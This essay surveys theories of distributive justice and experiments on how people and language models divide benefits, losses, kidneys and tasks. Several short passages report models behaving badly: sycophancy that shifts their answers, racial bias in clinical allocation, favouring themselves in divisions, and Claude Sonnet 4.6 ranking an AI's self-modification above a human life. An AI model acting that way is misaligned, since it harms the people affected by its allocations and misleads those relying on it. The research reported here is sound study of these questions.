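Harsanyi assumes the chooser has an equal chance of being anyone. The chooser knows how good each outcome is for the person who gets it and maximises expected utility, so picks the plan with the highest average welfare. With a fixed population, that plan also has the highest total, so the chooser picks Plan 1. This argument is separate from Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, and it gives everyone's welfare equal weight, whereas the theorem does not specify the weights.

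Rawls doesn't let the chooser assign any probabilities. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak, 2017) explains that Rawls thought a chooser in this situation would follow maximin, which leads to Plan 4. He also assumed that the chooser cares little about gains above the level that maximin guarantees, and that the other options could leave them far below it. The second assumption doesn't fit the outage example, because Plan 2 leaves the worst-off district only two units lower than Plan 4 does and every other district better off.

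The case for maximin therefore depends mostly on the chooser not knowing the probabilities. If the chooser had an equal chance of living in each district, maximin would mean refusing to risk 2 units for a three-in-four chance of gaining between 4 and 22. Harsanyi assigns equal chances to express the moral idea that everyone's interests start with the same weight. Rawls can reply that the chooser has no evidence for equal chances, but nobody needs evidence about the population to accept that moral idea.

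Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances and comparable welfare levels, but denies that a rational chooser has to maximise expected utility. In her theory, people can differ in how much they care about the worse possibilities. Plan 1 guarantees 6 units and offers a 75% chance of 18 more, a 50% chance of a further 36 and a 25% chance of another 40. Someone who maximises expected utility multiplies each gain by its probability. A more cautious person weights each gain by less than its probability, for example by squaring the probabilities, which turns 75%, 50% and 25% into about 56%, 25% and 6%. With four districts, squaring is equivalent to giving the worst-off position a weight of 7/16, the next 5/16, the next 3/16 and the best-off 1/16.

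| | Average level (Harsanyi) | Lowest level (Rawls) | Cautious value, with squared probabilities (Buchak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 47.50 | 6 | 27.63 |
| Plan 2 | 45.00 | 10 | 27.75 |
| Plan 3 | 43.50 | 6 | 26.13 |
| Plan 4 | 36.75 | 12 | 24.31 |

This chooser narrowly prefers Plan 2. If we replace the square with other powers, Plan 1 is best for exponents below about 1.9 and Plan 4 for exponents above about 4.3.

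To decide how cautious the chooser should be when people reasonably differ about risk, Buchak considers how we take risks for others. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt a shoulder, and a muscle spasm and a pulled muscle are equally likely. Heat would relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly relieve a pulled muscle. People might reasonably choose either for themselves, but Buchak thinks we should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, even if most people would take the chance on heat. By contrast, if we don't know whether the acquaintance likes chocolate or vanilla ice cream, the fact that most people prefer chocolate is a good reason to buy chocolate.

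She concludes that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as the most cautious reasonable person would. Behind the veil, this principle gives extra weight to the worse-off and some weight to everyone. It also explains why people accept more risk for themselves than they accept inequality between others, because it lets individuals gamble with their own prospects but doesn't let anyone else decide to do so for them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve used this difference to argue against the priority view.

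The shoulder case is convincing, but it doesn't show where reasonable caution ends. Buchak thinks someone who never drives for fear of an accident is too cautious. She also thinks better-off people could fairly easily accept losing 20 units so that the worse-off gain 10, but perhaps not losing 2,000 for the same gain. Moving from Plan 2 to Plan 4 takes 35 units from A, B and C to give D two, a trade that falls between her two examples. The right degree of caution is therefore about as hard to settle as the priority parameter.

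Her standard also differs from the prioritarian one because its weights depend on rank. The welfare of an unaffected party can change the choice, as it can under the egalitarian rule in the case of Able, Baker and Rick.

### Income floors in the laboratory

Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, tested two predictions they drew from Rawls: that people behind a veil of ignorance would agree unanimously on a principle, and that they would choose the difference principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, describe 98 such experiments with students in Canada, Poland and the United States.

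Each group of five students read about four principles: the highest floor income, the highest average income, the highest average with a set floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. The students had to pass a test on the principles. They then made four practice choices for money, and after each one they drew a slip that put them in an income class and showed what they would have earned under the other principles. Finally, the group discussed the principles and voted by secret ballot. If the vote was unanimous, the experimenters drew an income distribution that fitted the chosen principle and gave each student a random place in it. Otherwise, they drew any distribution at random.

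The table summarises one sample problem, which offered four distributions of yearly income across five income classes. The averages are weighted by class size. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the sizes for the experiment as 5%, 10%, 50%, 25% and 10%, from richest to poorest.

| | Average income | Lowest income | Gap between richest and poorest |
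|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution 1 | $20,750 | $12,000 | $20,000 |
| Distribution 2 | $19,150 | $13,000 | $15,000 |
| Distribution 3 | $19,850 | $14,000 | $17,000 |
| Distribution 4 | $18,050 | $15,000 | $6,000 |

Maximizing the average means choosing Distribution 1, and maximizing the floor means choosing Distribution 4. A floor constraint of $14,000 leads to Distribution 3, and a range limit of $15,000 leads to Distribution 2.

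Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose a floor constraint, ten chose the highest average and one chose the highest floor. Deck and colleagues later repeated the experiment with AI agents and compared their results with those of 34 of the human groups. Of these 34, 23 chose a floor constraint, two a range limit, one the highest average and one the highest floor, while seven reached no agreement. All seven were in Poland, where the experimenters stopped the discussion after five minutes. Groups that could talk for as long as they liked always agreed.

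The transcripts show why floor constraints were popular. Many students wanted a safety net but worried that generous support would discourage work. One student didn't want to see people starve, but added, "I don't want anybody to limit my income".

Their agreement left the level of the floor open, and each group had to set its own. The levels ranged from $2,000 to $24,000, with averages between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American sites and $19,700 in Poland. In the sample problem, every distribution already meets a floor of $11,000, so that floor has no effect and the group ends up with the highest average. The level also matters in the outage example, where a floor of 6 leads to Plan 1, a floor of 10 to Plan 2 and a floor of 12 to Plan 4, and no plan meets a floor above 12. Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that the location of the experiment and the students' attitudes to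 redistribution explained 57% of the variation in the floors, so the veil did not remove political disagreement about the level.

They conclude that the results support neither Harsanyi nor Rawls. This is unfair to Harsanyi, because they presented his view as maximising average income, whereas he would maximise average utility. If very low incomes cause the most hardship, a utilitarian chooser may also want an income floor. The evidence against Rawls is stronger. Teng, Yang and Wang find that experiments of this kind have generally not supported the difference principle, and cite two in which only 13.7% and 9% of participants acted on it. Rawls later softened his position, allowing in his introduction to the paperback edition of *Political Liberalism* that a principle of improving social well-being while guaranteeing everyone adequate means was also a reasonable conception of justice.

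The experiments provide less evidence about the other standards in the outage example. No prioritarian principle was on the list, although groups could propose one. Most groups also divided gains rather than losses. In one variant, students received a $40 credit and chose how to divide reductions from it. At the Canadian site, the average floor was $10,357 in the groups that divided gains and $10,167 in those that divided losses. However, this comparison included only 13 groups, the possible final payments were the same in both versions, and nobody risked their own money.

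### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

More recently, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, asked 2,508 people in the UK to choose a principle for an AI assistant, across five online studies. Participants harvested trees in groups of four, with one field each, and earned a bonus that depended on their own harvest. Some fields had far more trees than others. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the rich fields, or help the players who started with the least. One set of participants chose the principle behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and a control group chose afterwards.

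The paper calls helping the worst-off players "prioritarian", but it defines the principle as maximising the minimum outcome, which is closer to maximin.

The table gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of a choice are the chance that someone makes it divided by the chance that they don't. If half the control group made a choice, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% made it behind the veil.

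| Study | Participants | Version | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off | Odds ratio for keeping the choice later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic | 9.3 | 8.6 |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 891 | Real-time game | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 | No significant effect |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect | No significant effect |

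The two large studies give the most reliable estimates. In the first, the odds ratio is 9.3 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6).

For the last column, the experimenters gave participants a new random field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. The figures cover only people whose first choice had helped them but would no longer do so. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept that choice, compared with 30% in the control group. Among those who had chosen the largest harvest, 29% kept their choice in the veil group and 33% in the control group. The veil therefore made people more likely to keep the principle of helping the worst-off, but not the principle of maximizing the harvest. The extra round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by keeping their choice.

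Weidinger and colleagues think that fairness influenced choices behind the veil more than the wish to insure against a bad field did. In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51.2% of the variation in these choices, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5% and political orientation for at most 2.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because participants explained themselves after choosing, and "fair" is a natural word for a decision to help the player with the fewest trees. The fourth study also gives some support to the insurance explanation, because the veil still had an effect when participants knew that no other person would gain or lose. Even there, mentions of fairness predicted choices better than attitudes to risk did (29.8% against 8.9%).

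Most people behind the veil in Weidinger and colleagues' harvesting game chose to help the worst-off, whereas almost none of Frohlich and Oppenheimer's groups chose the highest floor. The options each study offered may explain much of this difference. Only one option in the harvesting game protected the worst-off, but Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students could choose a floor and keep most of the gains above it. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing such mixed principles for AI. Until someone does, their results show that people prefer helping the worst-off to maximising the total, but not that they want an AI system to follow maximin.

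### What a choice behind the veil can justify

Frohlich and Oppenheimer argue that a consensus has a claim to ethical validity if the experiment has made people impartial. Their evidence of impartiality is that the students' backgrounds did not predict which principle a group chose. But most groups chose the same principle, so there was little variation to predict. Even among the 76 groups that had to decide unanimously and did, only 20 chose a principle that was every member's favourite. The other groups compromised, which is evidence of what people will accept more than of what they think is right.

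Even people who wholeheartedly agree on a principle could be mistaken. The veil prevents them from favouring themselves, but they may still misunderstand the options or respond to how the options are described. The fifth harvesting study used the same charts as the first but left out the descriptions of the principles, and the veil had no significant effect. Weidinger and colleagues accept that experiments can inform the moral question but cannot settle it.

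Ordinary people's choices are also a problematic way to decide between the three arguments. Buchak thinks the typical attitude to risk is the wrong one to use because it would expose cautious people to risks they have not accepted. She adds that it would give extra weight to the very best-off as well as the very worst-off, since people tend to overweight small chances of both good and bad outcomes. Harsanyi and Rawls likewise described idealised choosers, not average experimental participants. A survey of choices behind the veil could show that the public disagrees with all three without showing which of them is wrong.

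The experiments are more useful for finding rules that people will accept. Agents that run a grid need a rule that residents still support after learning how it affects them, and the harvesting game suggests that a rule that helps the worst-off is more likely to keep that support. But a student who drew a low income had voted for the principle that produced it. D's residents have not voted for any plan, and they have not consented to one just because they would have agreed to it behind a veil.

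### A language model as the chooser

People can't forget their class, race or upbringing just because an experimenter asks them to. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that a language model might come closer to Rawls's chooser, since it has no social position of its own but has learned from text by people in many different positions. Neuman thinks a model might reach impartiality by combining identities in a "view from everywhere", rather than by removing them as Rawls tried to do.

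Impartial-sounding answers could have less impressive sources, as Neuman points out. A model might be averaging the opinions in its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated, English-speaking institutions that wrote much of it, or using language that its developers rewarded. The paper proposes several tests to tell these apart:

- Give the model the same decision with no assigned identity, with an identity such as employer or worker, and behind a veil. Compare versions of the veil that use different probabilities, because Harsanyi's equal chances may lead to a different policy from Rawls's priority for the worst-off.
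- Describe invented groups, called the Orins, Belans and Taves, by their size, income, health and exposure to risk. If the model decides differently only when the groups have familiar names, it is responding to the names.
- Make a historically dominant group the poorest in a fictional society, and check whether the model protects whoever is actually worst off.
- Compare a model before and after its developers train it to give approved answers, to find out where any concern for the worst-off comes from.

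Neuman reports no results from these tests, but there is already some reason to expect failures. When GPT-5 allocated clinical resources, it strongly favoured Indigenous patients over White patients with identical needs, even though it has no race of its own.

A model also differs from the choosers that Harsanyi and Rawls imagined, who do not know their positions and have to be careful because they will live with the result. A model has no position and loses nothing whichever district it imagines itself in, so its answer is an opinion about fairness rather than a choice under risk. Neuman similarly notes that a model can describe hunger and discrimination without having experienced either.

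Better training data would not remove the difficulty. Wealthy and literate people have written a disproportionate share of the available text. Developers could give other people's views more weight, but they would have to decide whether to weight people by numbers, vulnerability or past exclusion, which is itself a question about justice. Neuman therefore limits the model to an advisory role in which the people affected can correct and contest its recommendations.

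The proposal is weakest for the kind of agent that would run a power grid. Neuman warns that a model with lasting goals, resources and a role in an organisation may change from a detached adviser into an interested party. An agent whose employer rewards it for keeping district A supplied has a position in the dispute, even though it doesn't live in any of the four districts.

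## What current models choose when they allocate alone

A language model asked which of the four outage plans it would adopt will usually give a sensible reason for its answer, but it may not follow the principle it explains. Its choices are therefore better evidence than its explanations. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three small models (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) on different versions of the same moral question, posed from within a single ethical theory such as utilitarianism. Some of the questions set fairness against efficiency. The paper translated the answers into formal logic and found that up to 78% of pairs of answers contradicted each other, depending on the theory and the scenario.

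### What a choice gives up

We can measure how far a choice departs from a standard by comparing its result on that standard's measure with the best available result. Suppose a model picks Plan 2. Total welfare is 180 instead of a possible 190, so the choice departs from the utilitarian standard by 10 units. The worst-off district ends at 10 instead of a possible 12, a departure of two units from maximin. Two districts end below the threshold instead of a possible one, a departure of one district from the headcount standard. Plan 2 is the best choice by total shortfall or the sum of logarithms, so its departure from those standards is zero.

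| Choice | Total welfare | Sum of logarithms | Districts below 25 | Total shortfall | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Plan 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 16 | 0.49 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Plan 4 | 43 | 0.46 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Random choice, on average | 17.25 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.5 |

The columns use different units, so we can't conclude from the row for Plan 2 that the model is closer to maximin (2) than to the utilitarian standard (10). The last row helps because it shows what a model would give up by picking plans at random. A model that picks Plan 2 does better than chance on total welfare and on the lowest level, and slightly worse than chance on headcount. The last column measures departures only from maximin, since no single number can represent leximin.

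A single choice can't show which principle a model follows, because several principles can favor the same plan. A model may also depart from a principle by mistake, for example by aiming for the largest total but adding wrongly. A good test therefore needs many choices and a check that the model can do the arithmetic.

### A test on losses

The most direct test on losses comes from Becquey, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation*, a short paper for a conference on AI agents in May 2026. It assumes that a model ranks outcomes by a power mean of the losses,

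M(p) = (w₁s₁^p + w₂s₂^p + … + wₙsₙ^p)^(1/p),

where sᵢ is the loss to group i and wᵢ is the group's weight, which the experimenters set. The model prefers the outcome with the lower score. When p is 1, the score is the average loss, so the model is utilitarian. Larger values of p give more influence to the largest losses, and when p is infinite only the single largest loss counts.

The experimenters estimate a model's p by asking it to compare pairs of outcomes. Suppose two groups have equal weight, and the model must choose between both losing 6 and one losing 10 while the other loses nothing. The two outcomes have the same score when p is about 1.36, so a model that prefers the equal losses must have a higher p, and one that prefers the single loss must have a lower p. If it prefers the equal losses, the next question might replace the 10 with an 8, which separates values of p above and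 below about 2.4. Each answer narrows the range, as in a binary search. The search took no more than ten questions on average and never more than 25.

Becquey and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version), Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout. They ran 100 searches starting from p = 1 and 100 starting from p = infinity. In a disaster relief scenario, all four models came out as roughly utilitarian when the search started from 1, but tended to be more egalitarian when it started from infinity. Llama 4 Scout was more egalitarian than Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3.

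A model with a settled value of p would give the same result from both ends, so these searches didn't find one. Becquey and colleagues suspect sycophancy, the tendency of models to say what they think the user wants to hear. The early questions may suggest a point of view, which the model then adopts. They propose asking some random questions first to weaken this effect. An auditor who ran the search from only one end would have reported a clear but misleading answer.

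Even a stable result would not have shown how a model treats people who start out badly off. The power means rank losses and ignore the positions in which people end up. Here are the losses in the outage example, from largest to smallest:

- Plan 1: 6, 6, 0, 0
- Plan 2: 8, 6, 6, 2
- Plan 3: 10, 8, 6, 4
- Plan 4: 30, 15, 10, 0

When each plan's losses are ranked by size, no loss under Plan 1 is larger than the loss at the same rank under another plan. With equal weights, every power mean therefore selects Plan 1, including the one at the egalitarian extreme. A model could score as a perfect egalitarian on this test by choosing Plan 1, even though that plan puts the whole loss on the two poorest districts and leximin over final positions ranks it last. A test of leximin would have to include how well off each group was before the losses.

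### Giving out work

In most other experiments, models divide benefits. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 models allocate work among 12 smaller language models of very different ability. Each of the 63 runs had 50 tasks, either factual questions or mathematics problems. The allocating model assigned the tasks one at a time and could reassign a task if the recipient got it wrong. After every round, it saw how efficient and equal its allocation had been so far.

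The benchmark treats a task as a chance to work, so recipients with more tasks count as better off. It measures equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, so the score is 1 when everyone receives the same number of tasks and near 0 when one recipient gets them all. Efficiency is the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which depends on answer length. The next table compares some of the models with three simple rules.

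| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Kimi-K2-0711 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Grok-4-0709 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 |

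All 20 models divided the work less equally than a random draw would have. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation, and Shi, Ma and colleagues keep this conclusion in the July 2026 version.

The figures support only part of that claim. The models gave up a lot of equality but gained surprisingly little efficiency in return. Hunyuan-TurboS was the most efficient of the 20, yet it still fell almost 53 points short of a rule that can be written in one line of code. GPT-5-High was only about five points more efficient than the rule that favours whoever has had the fewest tasks, and its allocation was less than half as equal. Grok 4 did worse than that rule on both measures. If we accept output as the utilitarian measure, these are large departures from utilitarianism.

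Part of the reason seems to be misjudgement. The models began with each recipient's public rating, and the models that rank highest as chatbots tended to keep trusting the ratings after the results had contradicted them. A model that does this isn't sacrificing equality for output, just as a manager isn't when they keep giving work to the person with the best CV although others do it better.

Output is also probably the wrong thing for a utilitarian to count here. If a recipient's welfare is the number of tasks it receives, total welfare hardly depends on who receives them, and a utilitarian would have little reason to prefer one division to another. The experiment shows that models tolerate inequality while pursuing a goal, even if they pursue it badly, but not that they maximise anyone's welfare.

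### Dividing goods that people value differently

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, used problems that come closer to the four standards, because each person's valuation of every item was known. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro ten problems that Dorothea Herreiner and Clemens Puppe had put to people in a study from 2007, and asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. (Cookson, Ebadian and Shah have done separate work on how models understand fairness.)

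In another example, three items are worth 45, 20 and 35 to one person and 35, 40 and 25 to another.

| Division | First person | Second person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Highest minimum | 45 | 65 | 110 |
| Perfectly equal | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Making the outcome perfectly equal requires throwing the second item away, which loses 50 units of total value and leaves the worse-off person with ten units less than they could have had. Like the fault that brought every district down to D's level, this achieves equality by levelling down. Utilitarian, prioritarian and leximin agents would all reject it.

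In one of the ten problems, 32.6% of the human participants chose the perfectly equal division, whereas GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. In another, a small sum of money could even out the differences, and 55.1% of people found the one division that did so without wasting anything. GPT-4o found it in 8% of its attempts, Gemini in 2%, and the others never did. The models more often proposed envy-free divisions, in which nobody prefers someone else's share, or divisions that left no way of helping one person without hurting another. They favoured the worst-off person mainly when the resulting division was also envy-free.

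In another experiment, some models often chose equal divisions, which complicates the contrast's suggestion that people care more about equality than models do. When Hosseini and Khanna offered models a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o chose the perfectly equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it more than 70% of the time in four of them. Llama 3 and Gemini almost never chose it, and Gemini mostly chose the division with the largest total.

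GPT-4o and Claude seem to have favoured equality all along without being able to work out how to achieve it, and their explanations support this reading. The models tended to give items one by one to whoever valued them most, which rarely produces an equal result, and they often compared numbers incorrectly. In a later summary of this research, *Ethical Decision-making with AI*, Khanna (2026) adds that models struggled to produce equal divisions even when told to. A developer who saw only the first experiment might try to change the models' values when the problem was partly their arithmetic.

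### Sharing a fixed sum

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a staff paper from the US Federal Reserve system, seems to contradict the Leaderboard. It tested ten open-weight models, including versions of Mistral, Phi 4, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 and Llama 4, with a version of the dictator game. The model has a pot of money and offers another player a share. If the other player refuses, the model keeps everything, so it has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most models still offered close to half, but Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered very little.

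To compare the models with people, Cook and colleagues fitted a formula based on one by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. A model that offers a share p gets the value

v(p) = (1 − p) − α·max(1 − 2p, 0) − β·max(2p − 1, 0).

The first term is the share the model keeps. The second penalizes it for having more than the other player, and the third penalizes it for having less. Below half, each extra percentage point offered lowers the model's share by one point but narrows the gap by two, so an equal split is best whenever α is above 0.5.

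Estimated α was about 1.5 to 3.7 for eight models and about 0.17 for Llama 4 Maverick. Gemma 3's offers never varied, so the method gave no estimate for it. Cook and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that puts both weights below 0.5 for people. On this measure, most of the models show far stronger inequality aversion than people do.

The preference was easy to remove. When the experimenters rewrote the game as a currency trade in which a trader could offer a buyer a discount, with the same payoffs as before, offers generally moved towards zero, and both Llama 4 models offered nothing. However, the reframing may have changed more than the wording. Someone who would share a windfall equally with a stranger has no obvious reason to give a bank a discount, and could consistently do the first and refuse the second.

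A stronger reason for doubt is that the models recognised the original game. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% by citing research that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50%. That finding comes from a different game, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing, whereas here a refusal would have let the model keep the whole pot. At least some of the apparent generosity may come from imperfect recall of economics papers.

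### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The Leaderboard models accepted severe inequality, while the Federal Reserve models mostly split the money equally. No model took part in both experiments, so the difference could come from the models or from the tasks, which differed in ways that would matter to any allocator.

One difference between the experiments is how much equality reduces the total. Dividing a pot of money equally doesn't shrink it, but in the Leaderboard, the most equal rule was less than a third as efficient as the most efficient one. An allocator that preferred equality when it didn't reduce the total, and a higher total when equality reduced it a lot, would look egalitarian in the first experiment and utilitarian in the second without changing its values.

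Models also allocate differently when they are one of the parties. When Mistral Small 3.1 advised a player in the dictator game, it recommended giving away about 1% of the pot. When it had to play that role itself, in a scenario written in the third person, it offered about 44%. Llama 4 Scout changed by a similar amount. When Hosseini and Khanna made models participants in their problems, the models sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes sacrificed their own share.

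Models' generosity in the dictator game doesn't extend to every case where they have a stake. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models that they were one of four people dividing ten items, such as pirates sharing treasure. The models then judged whether their own share was acceptable, or decided whether to swap it for someone else's. The models set a stricter standard of fairness than people did in the same situations. Unlike people, they almost never agreed to a swap that would help someone else at their own expense.

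The September 2026 experiment included GPT-5.6-Terra, one of the newest models in any of these studies. That model gave the same answer as the matching human participant 61% of the time. Phi-4, a far smaller model, did so 67% of the time, so greater capability didn't bring the answers closer to people's.

Finally, instructions can change how models allocate even when the task stays the same. Shi and colleagues told ten of their models either that inequality would be penalized or that equality would be rewarded. Either instruction raised the equality score by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by six or seven points. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of explanation, its equality score fell from 0.59 to 0.45. A grid operator that limits how much its agents write, perhaps to save money, could therefore change who loses power.

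### Choosing between patients

Medical cases are closer to the outage example, because whoever misses out may suffer a severe loss. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 models to allocate one kidney between two patients. Seven of the models answered both with and without extended reasoning, making 19 versions in all. Patient B had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs before developing kidney disease and had since stopped. Patient A had never done any of these things, and the two patients were otherwise alike.

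In an earlier study with the same question, 67.6% of people gave the kidney to Patient A, 3.2% gave it to Patient B, and the rest left it to chance. The models mostly left it to chance, and chose Patient A 9.4% of the time with reasoning and 24.7% without it. Like people, the models answered that Patient B was responsible for the behaviour, but they rated it unfair to let this decide who got the kidney. Their average unfairness rating was 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.9 for people.

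None of the four standards gives a reason to favour Patient A, so in this respect the models were closer to the standards than people were. This also means the kidney cases can't show which standard a model follows. But they suggest that most models would not take extra units from district B for causing the shortage.

Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini chose Patient B about 20% of the time. Claude Haiku without reasoning always allocated the kidney and a lung cancer treatment by random draw, but gave a hip replacement to Patient A in 85% of trials. In the hip case, smoking made recovery from surgery harder, so a model could favour Patient A because of the expected benefit rather than blame.

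Models are less likely to leave the decision to chance when patients differ in other ways. In a 2025 kidney study by John Dickerson and colleagues, the patients varied in age, health, drinking and number of dependants. Khanna, who worked on the study, reports that models expressed indecision far less often than people did. GPT-5's choices by race and occupation, described earlier, also show that a model that refuses to penalise a former smoker may not be impartial in other ways.

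Models may also confuse fairness with dividing resources equally. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 208 dilemmas about patients with rare diseases. Each dilemma had two medically defensible options that served different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes and treating patients justly. All 11 models gave priority to justice and mostly took it to mean equal shares of resources, even where patients' needs differed. None of the four standards recommends dividing resources this way as an aim.

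Models favoured justice in cases where a committee decided, the patient's welfare where clinicians decided, and the patient's wishes where the patient decided. Committees decided about 60% of the cases, so a different mix might have shown a weaker preference for justice.

### Exchange rates between lives

All four standards require impartiality, so a death in one country should count the same as an otherwise identical death in another. Mazeika and colleagues tested something close to this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of about 500, then looked for utilities that would explain the choices.

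In the model they fitted, each outcome has an average utility μ and some random variation σ. The probability of choosing A over B is

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) ÷ √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the model chooses each outcome half the time. The fitted utilities also give exchange rates, such as how many American lives a model would trade for one Japanese life. An impartial model would have a rate of one, and we can measure its departure by how far the rate is from that.

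Mazeika and colleagues argued that coherent values emerge as models become larger, and reported exchange rates as stable properties of each model. The finding of coherence has held up well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

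The exchange rates are less reliable because they vary with context. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models about 50 outcomes, including preventing one death in each of seven regions. They asked either with no context or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' rankings of the outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest, and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the newest Claude model they tested.

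When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was helping with a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when helping with a video script, and for none in the other three contexts. Testing the model without any context would not have revealed these differences.

Like the Atkinson weights, exchange rates need a meaningful zero. The choices reveal only differences between utilities, so Trhlik and colleagues set the outcome "no change" at zero. If two outcomes then have utilities of 3 and 2, the exchange rate is 1.5. Setting the zero one unit lower would make the utilities 4 and 3 and the rate 1.33, but the model's choices would be the same. Equal utilities give a rate of one wherever the zero is, so we can be more confident that a model values two lives unequally than we can be about the ratio between their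 values.

Even an unequal rate may reflect a model's factual beliefs. Preventing a death where people live longer may save more years of life, so a model could prefer it without caring more about the people there. Trhlik and colleagues also compared a year of life in each region, which removes part of this ambiguity.

A more basic criticism is that these are answers to questions about imaginary outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) classes them as stated preferences and instead studies which real tasks models choose. It also cites Zhou and Ackerman, who tried to improve models' work by offering outcomes the models preferred and found no reliable effect. A model that says it would trade two lives in one country for one in another may never act on this when it allocates ambulances. But the answers still matter for an agent that has to rank written descriptions of outage plans, because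 that task is much like the ones in these experiments.

### How close models come to each standard

The next table summarizes the results. Most of the models are older than the ones people now use, and no experiment tested how a model allocates losses when given the parties' unequal starting levels.

| Standard | Closest evidence | How close the models came |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, for losses | Becquey and colleagues, May 2026: GPT-4.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout | Close when the search started at the utilitarian end, further away when it started at the other |
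| Utilitarian, for benefits | Shi and colleagues, October 2025: 20 models, with output in place of welfare | Far: efficiency of 35 to 69, against 122 for a simple rule |
| Utilitarian, for benefits | Hosseini and Khanna, 2025: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mixed: Gemini mostly chose the largest total from a menu, while GPT-4o and Claude chose equality |
| Prioritarian | No estimate of the priority parameter found | Unknown |
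| Sufficientarian, headcount | No test found | Unknown |
| Sufficientarian, shortfall | No test found | Unknown |
| Maximin and leximin, for final positions | Hosseini and Khanna, 2025: the same four models | Not close: models favoured the worst-off mainly when the division was also envy-free |
| Impartiality, which all four require | Hosseini and colleagues, August 2026: 12 models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 4 Scout | Mostly close when patients differed only in past behaviour |
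| Impartiality, which all four require | Trhlik and colleagues, June 2026: five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 | Unstable: exchange rates between outcomes changed with the context |
| Equal division, which none of the four requires | Cook and colleagues, December 2025: ten open-weight models | Close for most models with a fixed sum, until the experimenters reworded the task |
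| Equal division, which none of the four requires | Zhao and colleagues, August 2026: 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Close: models favoured equal shares over need |

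## What groups of models choose

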